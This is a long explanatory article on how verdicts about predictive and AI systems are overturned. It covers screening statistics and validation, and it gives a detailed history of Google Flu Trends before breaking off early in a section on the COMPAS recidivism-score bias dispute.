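# How Verdicts on AI Systems Are Reversed: Eight Cases from Google Flu Trends to Frontier Models

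## What a verdict on a predictive system rests on

A predictive system is software that estimates something its users do not yet know, such as whether a patient is developing sepsis or how many people in a region have influenza this week. A verdict is the prevailing judgement, among the public or experts, of whether a predictive system or one of the later general-purpose AI models works, is fair or is dangerous. Later evidence has overturned some verdicts, and a few have changed twice.

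From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends used the frequency of certain searches to estimate the rate of influenza-like illness in the United States. Commentators first cited it as proof of what big data could do and then, after it grossly overestimated the 2012–13 flu season, as proof of hubris about big data. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) called this bad reputation "probably misplaced". It found that the estimates, once corrected with official figures from the preceding weeks, were closer to the final count than the incomplete official figures that health agencies had at the time.

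The fall from favour was a reversal, a change in the verdict from favourable to unfavourable or vice versa. The reassessment was a rehabilitation, a second reversal in which people judge a discredited system, or the method behind it, useful after all. In this case only the method was rehabilitated, since Google had closed the service four years before Kandula and Shaman wrote.

Medicine has a related concept, the medical reversal, in which a trial finds against a practice that doctors have already adopted. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) counted 396 reversals in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. Reversals can themselves be unreliable. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* started with 68 candidates from cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. Systematic reviews confirmed 20 and refuted four, and nobody had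 pooled the evidence for 41.

### Which version, against what truth, compared with what

Unlike a drug, software often changes before a second team tests it, so the first thing to establish about a verdict is which version the testers used. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, argues that whether a finding stays true depends on how it is worded. The mere fact that a named model scored 68% on a given date remains true, but the next release can falsify the claim that "large language models" score 68%, because that claim describes a changing population. Iacono examined 40 publications, which were hand-picked for variety and so don't represent the whole field. In 35 of them, at least one tested model family already had a public successor when the work appeared, and only seven identified the exact build.

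*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models and estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category. Yet the median paper tested a model weaker than the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at the time. The size of that gap is less certain. The median was 10.45 points on a capability index where 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, but only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests. Results also depend on a model's settings, but of the full-text articles on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that ability was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a finding isn't necessarily wrong because the model tested was behind the frontier. A newer model might fail in the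 same way, and someone would have to run the test again to find out.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between a model's release and the publication of a study about it. The mean grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. Randomised trials, which give the strongest evidence because they assign participants to conditions by chance, tested older models than most other designs did, and 62% of them tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. But trials of families still under development lagged no more than other studies did. That comparison rests on only 22 trials, but if it holds, the trials' extra lag comes mainly from which models researchers choose, and they could change that without working faster.

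A verdict also rests on the reference standard, the record that testers take as the truth when they score a system's outputs. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline for studies of medical tests, defines it as the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present, but the best available method can be poor. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and agreed unanimously on 52. Software's score would depend on which of those radiologists it was compared with. In dentistry, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses a label that picked up only 27% of the disease visible when pathologists examined the tissue. The reporting guidelines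 in that field require authors to describe their reference standard, but not to say whether the label was established independently of the image that the software reads.

A verdict also depends on what the system is compared with, which may be existing practice, a simple rule or a human expert. A system that misses a third of all cases looks bad compared with perfect detection, but rather good if the ward's staff miss half. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* distinguishes comparisons of a model with a clinician, of one model with another, and of clinicians who have the software's help with clinicians who do not. A hospital needs the first comparison if it plans to replace clinicians with the software, and the last if it plans to assist them.

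### The measures

Suppose that a system screens 1,000 people for some condition, and that 100 of them have it. The numbers are invented.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the outcome, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of real cases it misses, 20%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system does not flag, 810 of 900, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases it does flag, 10%. Each of the last four rates describes people already known to have the outcome or not to have it. A doctor or judge who sees a flag doesn't know that yet and wants to know how likely the flag is to be right.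 That likelihood is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are real, which here is 80 of 170, or 47%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people classified correctly, is 89% here. A system that never flagged anybody would score 90%.

The PPV follows from the other figures by Bayes' theorem, as *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives it:

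PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of the population that is both ill and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that is well but flagged. When an outcome is rare, the well vastly outnumber the ill, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. If sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90% but the base rate falls to 1%, the system produces 8 correct flags and 99 false ones among 1,000 people, and the PPV is about 7%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it is below 1%. If a researcher tests the same system on a sample of half cases and half healthy controls, a common way to save resources, the PPV is 89%.

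When cases are rare, even an algorithm with high specificity can have a low positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who are cases. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of software meant to identify patients at risk. In a study of 600 children in emergency departments, nearly half of whom were cases, the PPV was 90%. In another, of 530,639 mental health outpatients, 0.7% were cases and the PPV was 4%, with nearly the same specificity (92%) but lower sensitivity. Spittal and colleagues also calculated the PPV of a hypothetical algorithm ten times as likely to flag a case as a non-case: 66% for repeat self-harm among patients discharged after self-harm, 17% for suicide in the same group, and 0.1% for suicide in the general population.

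A system can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, depending on how much harm a false alarm does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively whenever that probability reaches 10%, an often recommended threshold, accept up to nine needless extensive operations for each one that a patient needed. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%, and statistics cannot settle their disagreement because it is about harms.

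All the figures in the table are for a single threshold. A lower threshold would catch more cases but also flag more healthy people. Researchers who want a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the system scores a random case above a random non-case. With 100 cases and 900 non-cases there are 90,000 pairs, and if the case has the higher score in 79,200 of them, the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

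The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it does not reflect the base rate, and a model can have a high AUROC and a tiny PPV. In the studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled, AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93. The AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities are right. Van Calster and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though women almost certain to have cancer would then appear to be at negligible risk. They conclude that no AUROC is high enough to justify calling a model "useful".

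### From one setting to another

Bossuyt and colleagues argue that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present, which tests they have already had, and how the researchers define the reference standard. Introductory texts often treat both as fixed properties of the test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them stable "for all intents and purposes", though it grants that there are exceptions. The history of medical prediction models supports Bossuyt and colleagues, and there are several reasons why a model that scores well in one place can have a mediocre score elsewhere.

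Overfitting arises first, while developers are building the model. An overfitted model has learned accidental quirks of its own data along with the real pattern. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrated this with the records of 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death from four real predictors and ten variables of pure noise, then scored each model on the same data used to build it. The AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 for models built on small samples, and was 0.815 for a model built on all the patients.

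The remedy is external validation, which tests a system on data from places or people that its developers did not use. Ideally, researchers with no stake in the result run the test. Scores tend to drop on the new data. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite an exercise in which 104 models for heart disease had a median AUROC of 0.76 in their developers' data and 0.64 outside it. About a third of that loss arose because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more.

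Sometimes the model had learned the wrong thing. One system spotted hip fractures on X-rays, but much of its apparent skill came from recognising which scanner had taken the image. Its AUROC was 0.78, which fell to 0.67 when researchers compared only patients alike in age, sex, pain and similar respects. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

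Independent tests of this sort are rarer than they should be. Collins and colleagues suspect that developers are slow to publish poor results about their own models and that journals find validation studies uninteresting. They also note that companies may keep a model secret, which makes outside testing impossible. Favourable studies are therefore more likely to be published.

Even a sound external validation goes out of date, because the data a system receives can change after its developers built it. This change is called dataset shift, which *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines as a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in training and in testing. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, became less accurate over the course of a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011. At the start, it predicted average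 mortality of 5.6% when actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when actual mortality was 2.8%. The AUROC showed no steady decline over that period, so anyone who watched only that number would have missed the growing overestimate. A system's success can also make its measured accuracy worse, because a warning counts as a false alarm if doctors act on it and save the patient.

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that nobody should ever call a prediction model "validated", though they accept that good recent results from dozens of varied sites would be reassuring.

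### Four questions

People who judge a system often confuse questions that need different evidence. The measures above test only whether the system predicts well or, for a general-purpose model, whether it does the task well.

Judging whether a predictive system is fair requires at least a breakdown of its results by group. Collins and colleagues mention the Framingham score, a heart-risk calculator that overestimated men's risk at every age in a British test. Even with a breakdown, people may disagree about whether a system is fair. If the invented system is applied to two groups with base rates of 10% and 1%, its error rates are the same in both, but 47% of its flags are correct in the first group and 7% in the second.

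Whether using the system improves outcomes is another separate question. A correct alarm does no good if the nurse already knew, or if there is no treatment to give. Answering the question means comparing outcomes with and without the system, preferably in a randomised trial. Such comparisons are rare. Of the 11,628 records on medical language models that Bin Tareaf and colleagues collected, 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Judgements that a system is dangerous are also about outcomes, since they are forecasts of what people will do with it.

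The last question is whether the system beats the alternative. The answer depends on how good the alternative is, so a poor predictor can win and a respectable one can lose. Spittal and colleagues found the new algorithms no better than the paper risk scales of the past fifty years, which clinical guidelines already advise against. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm, rather than using another score.

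The eight cases raise different combinations of these questions. They are Google Flu Trends; COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend; the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alarm; software that reads mammograms; models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest images; GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld as too risky to release; AI coding tools; and AI mathematics. Each was chosen because later evidence contradicted or qualified a strong public verdict on it, so the cases cannot show how often verdicts in general go wrong.

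## Google Flu Trends: praised, ridiculed and partly vindicated

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks influenza in the United States through weekly reports from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers, rather than by counting every case. It publishes the share of their patients who came in with influenza-like illness, meaning a fever above 100°F with a cough or a sore throat. That share includes people with other infections and leaves out anyone who stayed at home. It also arrives late, typically by one to two weeks when Google began its project. Google designed Flu Trends to estimate the same share from searches, without the delay. The CDC's figure was therefore both the system's prediction target and the standard for judging its accuracy.

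### From 50 million searches to 45

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), five from Google and one from the CDC, set out the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took the 50 million most common searches that Americans made between 2003 and 2008, on any subject, and counted how often people in each state made each one every week. They then divided each count by the total number of searches from that state that week, so that growth in the use of Google would not look like an epidemic. They counted each exact string of words separately, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were different searches.

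The model linking searches to illness was a straight line on the log-odds scale:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, Q is the share of searches that are related to it, β₀ and β₁ are the intercept and slope of the line, and ε is the error. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). If 2% of visits are for flu-like illness, the odds are 2 to 98 and the logit is about −3.9. A share must lie between 0% and 100%, but a logit can be any number, so a line on this scale never gives a share outside that range. With a slope of 1, doubling the odds that a search is flu-related doubles the estimated odds that a visit is.

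To choose the searches for Q, the team tested each of the 50 million separately, using 128 weeks of CDC figures for each of nine regions. For every search and region, they fitted the line to 96 of those weeks and correlated its estimates with the CDC's figures for the other 32. They did this four times, so that each week was used once for testing. A search's score was the average of its 36 correlations, after a standard rescaling. By the team's count, this took 450 million models. The scoring favored searches with a real connection to flu, because a search that tracked flu in one region by luck was unlikely to do so in all nine.

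Next the team combined the top-scoring searches in groups of different sizes and compared each group's estimates with CDC figures that had not been used to fit the model. The top 45 searches gave the best match. All 45 concerned flu or something closely related, including eleven about complications of flu and eight about cold and flu remedies. Nineteen of the next 55 had nothing to do with flu and tracked it only by coincidence, such as searches about high school basketball, which is played in winter. The fit worsened sharply when the 81st search, "oscar nominations", was added.

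Finally, the team fitted one line to all 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions) and tested it on 42 later weeks they had not used before. The correlation with the CDC's figures averaged 0.97 across the regions, with a low of 0.92. During the 2007–08 season, the team also sent the CDC weekly preliminary estimates, which were consistently available one to two weeks before the official reports.

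Ginsberg and colleagues concluded that searches could estimate flu-like illness accurately, and that such early detection might become an important line of defence against epidemics. They did not intend the system to replace ordinary surveillance or laboratory tests. They warned that the recall of a popular cold remedy could set off a false alert, and that in a pandemic worried but healthy people might search so much that the estimates came out too high.

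The favourable evidence was weaker than a correlation of 0.97 suggests. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, point out that the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with 12, 13, 14 and 15. The high correlation showed that the estimates rose and fell at the right times, but they could still have been much too high or too low. The test period was also much like the years used to build the model, with the usual winter outbreak and no pandemic. Because the CDC supplied no figures for the weeks outside the flu season, the model could not learn how people search when they catch flu in summer.

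### Too low in 2009, too high in 2012–13

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008. The following spring, as the usual flu season was ending, a new strain, the H1N1 "swine flu", spread from Mexico to the United States. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, compared the original model with an updated one that Google introduced on 24 September 2009. The errors below are root mean square errors, in percentage points of doctor visits.

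| | Before the pandemic | First wave (March–August 2009) | Second wave (August–December 2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, correlation | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Original model, error | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Updated model, correlation | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Updated model, error | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

People who say that Flu Trends missed the pandemic usually mean the first wave, when the original model's estimates were only weakly correlated with the CDC's. The correlation recovered in the second wave, and the model followed the epidemic's rise and fall and put the peak in the right week. But its errors were larger than in the first wave, because it badly underestimated how many people were going to the doctor.

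The main cause was dataset shift, in this case a change in what people searched for. Searches about complications of flu and their symptoms, including the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 48% of the search volume in the original model. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than expected for the amount of illness. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the CDC's figures closely, but searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well below them. Many people searched for "swine flu", but the model ignored that phrase because it had not tracked illness in any earlier season. Cook and colleagues add that the reference standard may have shifted too, since people with mild symptoms seem to have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks.

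The updated model used about 160 searches, and flu symptoms now made up 69% of their volume, up from 8%. Google had fitted the model to data up to 13 September 2009, so its excellent figures for the first wave are not a test. Most of the second wave came after that date and was a fair test, which the model passed. Cook and colleagues wrote that this gave them more confidence in future estimates and that Google would keep updating the model every year. However, the next revision that Kandula and Shaman list came in August 2013.

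By then Flu Trends, which had earlier underestimated flu levels, was overestimating them. In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Flu Trends' estimate was more than double the CDC's. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the estimate was too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

### The critique that discredited it

Four researchers published that count in *Science* in March 2014, in a critique that became the standard reference on the system's errors. They accused Google of "big data hubris", their term for the assumption that very large datasets can replace traditional data collection and analysis rather than supplement them.

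The critics' first charge was overfitting. Google had tested 50 million search terms against 1,152 data points, and with so many candidates some will match by accident. If only one unrelated search in 100,000 happened to fit, that would still be 500 searches. The critics described the first version as "part flu detector, part winter detector", and took the basketball searches that Google's engineers reported weeding out as a sign of accidental matches.

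The charge is only partly convincing. Ginsberg and colleagues guarded against lucky matches by using nine regions and a held-out test, and none of their 45 searches was about basketball or the Oscars. The model went wrong in 2009 because people with flu stopped searching for pneumonia, a term with an obvious link to the disease. The overestimates from 2011 onwards came from the updated model, which used different searches, so flaws in the original selection can't fully explain them. But the held-out test could not have exposed a model that merely detected winter, because flu in the test period also came in winter.

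The critics blamed those later errors on changes to Google's own search engine. In June 2011 the company announced that it had begun suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" would return possible diagnoses, which could prompt people to look up the difference between a cold and flu. Either change would increase flu-related searches even if flu cases had not increased. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu did rise and fall with the system's errors. This evidence is indirect, because Google never published the search terms its system used and the critics had to rely on a public tool that finds searches correlated with a given data series.

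The usual explanation at the time was that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for information about flu. Critics made the good argument that a panic in one winter could not explain two years of overestimates. Their other argument, that the 2009 version had performed well during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic, was weaker because Google had fitted that version to data from both periods. Cook and colleagues had also left two weeks of spring 2009 out of their calculations because of the intense media attention. News coverage may well have increased the overestimate at the 2012–13 peak.

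The critics' most damaging result came from comparing Flu Trends with a much simpler model they built, a regression that used only CDC figures from earlier weeks and the time of year. Its mean absolute error, the average size of its errors, was 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Flu Trends. Even CDC figures three weeks old predicted the current week better than Flu Trends did.

But the critics also combined the two sources in a model that used the CDC's earlier figures, the Flu Trends estimate and its recent errors. The error fell to 0.232, less than half that of Flu Trends alone and a quarter below that of the CDC data alone. The combination worked because an estimate that was too high one week was likely to be too high the next, so a model given last week's error could subtract most of it. The critics wrote that this adjustment could have largely corrected Flu Trends and would probably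 have kept it out of the headlines. They also said their findings did not mean that the system was useless.

Little of this reached the public. The press coverage that Kandula and Shaman cite includes a *Guardian* report that Flu Trends "is no longer good at predicting flu" and a *Forbes* column headed "Why Google flu is a failure". Google revised the model again in August 2014 and stopped publishing estimates a year later, without giving a reason.

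### What health officials knew at the time

Kandula and Shaman reassessed Google Flu Trends by asking what health officials had known in any given week. The CDC publishes its first figure for a week six days after the week ends, using the reports that have arrived by then. Late reports change the figure for at least two or three weeks, and sometimes for months. The 2014 critique, like most earlier studies, used only the final figures. Google built the system to predict those figures, so they are the right measure of its accuracy, but they should not be treated as an alternative to its estimates because nobody could have acted on them at the time. The critics' simple regression also had an unfair advantage because it used final figures for recent weeks, when only provisional ones would have been available.

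A newly released archive of the provisional figures allowed a fairer comparison. Kandula and Shaman scored both sources against the final figures for the whole country and ten regions. They used mean squared error, which squares each error before averaging and so penalises large errors heavily. The last two columns come from a second calculation, in which they tried to correct the Flu Trends estimates.

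| Season | Flu Trends | CDC provisional figure | Projection from earlier CDC figures | Flu Trends, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 0.274 | 0.191 | – | – |
| 2010–11 | 0.545 | 0.181 | 0.317 | 0.214 |
| 2011–12 | 0.353 | 0.158 | 0.187 | 0.152 |
| 2012–13 | 5.847 | 0.175 | 0.431 | 0.617 |
| 2013–14 | 0.290 | 0.083 | 0.273 | 0.221 |
| 2014–15 | 0.338 | 0.119 | 0.420 | 0.268 |
| All except 2012–13 | 0.364 | 0.143 | 0.301 | 0.215 |

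The Flu Trends estimates that Google published were less accurate than the provisional figures in every season. Their error was about 2.5 times as large in the ordinary seasons and 33 times as large in 2012–13. The final version of the model, used in 2014–15, was not much better than earlier versions.

Flu Trends had its estimate ready when the week ended, six days before the CDC's first figure. An official who wanted a number that day would otherwise have had to project one from the provisional figures for earlier weeks. Uncorrected Flu Trends did somewhat worse than such a projection in the ordinary seasons combined (0.382 against 0.301 in the second calculation), but better in 2014–15.

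The correction resembled what the critics had proposed. Kandula and Shaman used a random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each week it received the three latest CDC figures and the Flu Trends estimates for those three weeks and the current week. It learned from past seasons how the estimates tended to be wrong. In the ordinary seasons, this cut the error of Flu Trends by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. For 2012–13, the reduction was 80% according to the paper's abstract and 89% according to its detailed results. Either way, a routine correction using data available at the time would have prevented the worst of the failure.

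In four of five seasons, corrected Flu Trends data gave a better estimate of the current week than the one-week-ahead projection did, and it was available six days before the CDC's provisional figure. The exception was 2012–13, when the projection was more accurate. Kandula and Shaman conclude that the corrected data also beat the CDC's own first figure and arrived a week earlier. But the "CDC" error in their comparison appears to be the projection's, since it matches the error the paper reports elsewhere for forecasts one week ahead. The provisional figure itself was closer to the truth than corrected Flu Trends in every season but 2011–12.

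That head start also helped with forecasts. Kandula and Shaman predicted flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead, first from CDC figures alone and then with the corrected search estimate added as one more week of data. Adding the estimate lowered the overall mean squared error by a fifth, from 0.761 to 0.605, but made forecasts slightly worse in two of the ten regions. Kandula and Shaman attribute much of the gain to the extra week, because a forecast three weeks ahead is easier than one four weeks ahead.

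They also found that the errors of Flu Trends were much larger for single states than for regions, although the 2014 critics had thought its most promising use was tracking flu in small areas where the CDC publishes little. The errors tended to be largest in states with few people, possibly because there were too few searches to measure.

All of this was reconstructed years after the service closed. But Kandula and Shaman report that their own search-based estimates had no large errors during the 2017–18 and 2018–19 seasons, which both had unusually large and long outbreaks.

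### One number from last week

Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested a rule with no parameters to fit, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the whole period for which Flu Trends estimates exist, the rule's mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends. *Psychological AI*, a later article on the same comparison, adds that the rule did better in every year and against every version of Google's model.

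The rule did well partly because flu changes slowly from week to week, and partly because it makes no assumptions about seasons or searches. In 2009 it followed the rise of the new virus a week late. A variant that repeated the figure from the same week a year earlier did poorly, with an error of 0.73.

These results used the CDC's final figures, so Kandula and Shaman's objection applies to them. Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with the provisional figures. The gap narrowed, but the rule still had the lower error, at 0.27 compared with 0.42 for Flu Trends. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agrees that forecasters should always test complex models against simple rules. But she objects that the rule may have done better because it adapts quickly, which a more complex model can also do.

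Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared their rule only with Flu Trends on its own, so their test does not show whether combining searches with CDC data is worthwhile. Adding searches to CDC data cut the mean absolute error by 25% in the 2014 critique. In Kandula and Shaman's work, it cut the mean squared error of estimates for the current week by 29% in ordinary seasons, but by only 10% when 2012–13 is included. Searches were therefore a modest supplement to official data and a bad substitute for them. They could matter more where official data are slow or missing. Google offered estimates for 28 countries by 2011, but accuracy in the United States, where the CDC reports every week, is weak evidence of accuracy in places without such a system.

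### Search data after Flu Trends, and Google's return

Researchers later built models that combine official figures and search data from the start. One of them, ARGO ("autoregression with Google search data"), puts recent official figures and the volumes of individual searches into a single regression and refits it every week, so a search term that stops tracking illness loses its weight. *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends*, by Kandula, Pei and Shaman, used search data to forecast hospital admissions, which matter more than doctor visits to a hospital planning its beds.

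The approach is still in use. Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026), in *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*, combine Google search trends with official data to predict when outbreaks of several respiratory diseases will begin. Like Google in 2008, they use search data because surveillance still runs one to two weeks behind events.

However, search behaviour may be changing again. *Rising LLM Use Undermines Search-Based Indicators of Respiratory Hospitalizations* (Xu, Du and Gardner, 2026) finds that Google searches about symptoms become worse at predicting later hospital admissions as the use of large language models rises across American states. People may now be describing their symptoms to chatbots instead, though an association between two trends cannot establish that. If so, the problem is harder to fix than the one in 2009, because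 refitting a model can adjust for changes in the words people search for but can't recover searches they no longer make.

Google returned to flu prediction in November 2025, when it entered the 2025–26 season of the CDC's forecasting challenge, which began in 2013–14. According to *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026), teams predicted flu-like illness until 2019–20 and have predicted hospital admissions since 2021–22. Google's new forecasts predict hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead, whereas Flu Trends estimated current levels of flu-like illness.

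Google also uses a new method, in which a language model writes forecasting software, tests it on past data and keeps revising the versions that do best. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a first trial on COVID-19 hospital admissions. The resulting model had an average weighted interval score of 26, against 29 for the official ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many teams. The score penalises forecast ranges that are too wide or that miss the outcome, so lower is better. The trial was retrospective, so the outcomes were already known when Google built the model.

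The flu forecasts are a stricter test, because Google has to submit them before the admissions happen. Google Research (2026) reports that they have been "at or near the top" of the public flu leaderboard since the company began submitting, though the text of its announcement gives no scores. Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who runs the leaderboard, is a consultant on the project and a co-author of Google's paper on the forecasts, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. The leaderboard is therefore less independent than one would like, but anyone can score the forecasts again, because all submissions go into a public repository (CDC, *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*, 2026). Outsiders could never check Flu Trends so thoroughly, because its search terms remained secret.

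Google Research does not say whether the new forecasts use search data. A model can forecast admissions from past admissions alone, and a high rank achieved that way would vindicate Google's forecasters but not the idea behind Flu Trends.

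## COMPAS: a recidivism score and the dispute over whether it was biased

The two sides in the COMPAS dispute analysed the same records and got much the same numbers, but disagreed about whether those numbers amounted to racial bias. Critics and defenders of Google Flu Trends, by contrast, agreed that it was meant to estimate flu accurately and disagreed about what to compare it with.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software developed by Northpointe, now called Equivant, to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that the software uses up to 137 questionnaire items. According to Northpointe's documentation, the score for violent crime adds weighted points for past violence, past non-compliance and problems with work or education, and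 subtracts points for the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. The software then ranks the total against a local population to give a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Race is not an input, but some questions come close to asking about social class, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

Judges, parole boards and probation officers in several states used the scores. Broward County, Florida, where most of the evidence comes from, used them mainly to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

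### Its reputation before 2016

Many specialists thought such scores were better than officials' unaided judgement. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp summarise this view in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), citing more than sixty years of research in which statistical scores predicted reoffending better than professional judgement alone. They also saw a rare chance, with support from both political parties, to use the scores to reduce imprisonment.

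There was less evidence for any particular tool. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) cites a review of 19 tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, who found only one or two American studies of most of them, often by the tool's own developers. In Northpointe's 2009 study of COMPAS, when one of two defendants reoffended and the other did not, the reoffender had the higher score 68% of the time. The figure was similar for white defendants (69%) and Black defendants (67%).

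Few researchers had looked for racial bias in any of the tools. One who did, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, studied a different score among 532 men on a work-release programme in 2006. The score had wrongly classified 42.7% of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men. As US Attorney General, Eric Holder asked the federal Sentencing Commission to study possible bias in the scores used at sentencing, but the commission told ProPublica it was not doing so.

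### What ProPublica found in Broward County

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records up to April 2016. They counted defendants as recidivists if police arrested them again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, because Northpointe had written in its guide for practitioners that these scores attract more interest from supervision agencies.

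The table gives the results for the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in the two-year sample. The base rate is the share who were arrested again.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
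| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica also used a regression to adjust for age, sex, earlier crimes and later arrests, and estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

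*Machine Bias*, a news story by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), ran on 23 May 2016. Its subheading described software used across the country to predict future criminals as "biased against blacks". The story also reported that COMPAS was not very accurate for anyone. Of the people it flagged, 61% had a new arrest of any kind, and only 20% of those it flagged for violence had a new arrest for a violent crime.

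### The replies from Northpointe and from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

Defenders of COMPAS based their case on the last row of the table, which shows that the score was correct about as often for one group as for the other. ProPublica had reported this too, but had given more weight to the error rates.

Northpointe replied in July 2016 that the fair test is whether flagged people go on to reoffend at the same rate in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this rate the positive predictive value (PPV) and the criterion predictive parity. ProPublica's criterion, which Chouldechova calls error rate balance, compares groups among people with the same outcome rather than the same score. It requires equal false positive rates among people who did not reoffend and equal false negative rates among those who did.

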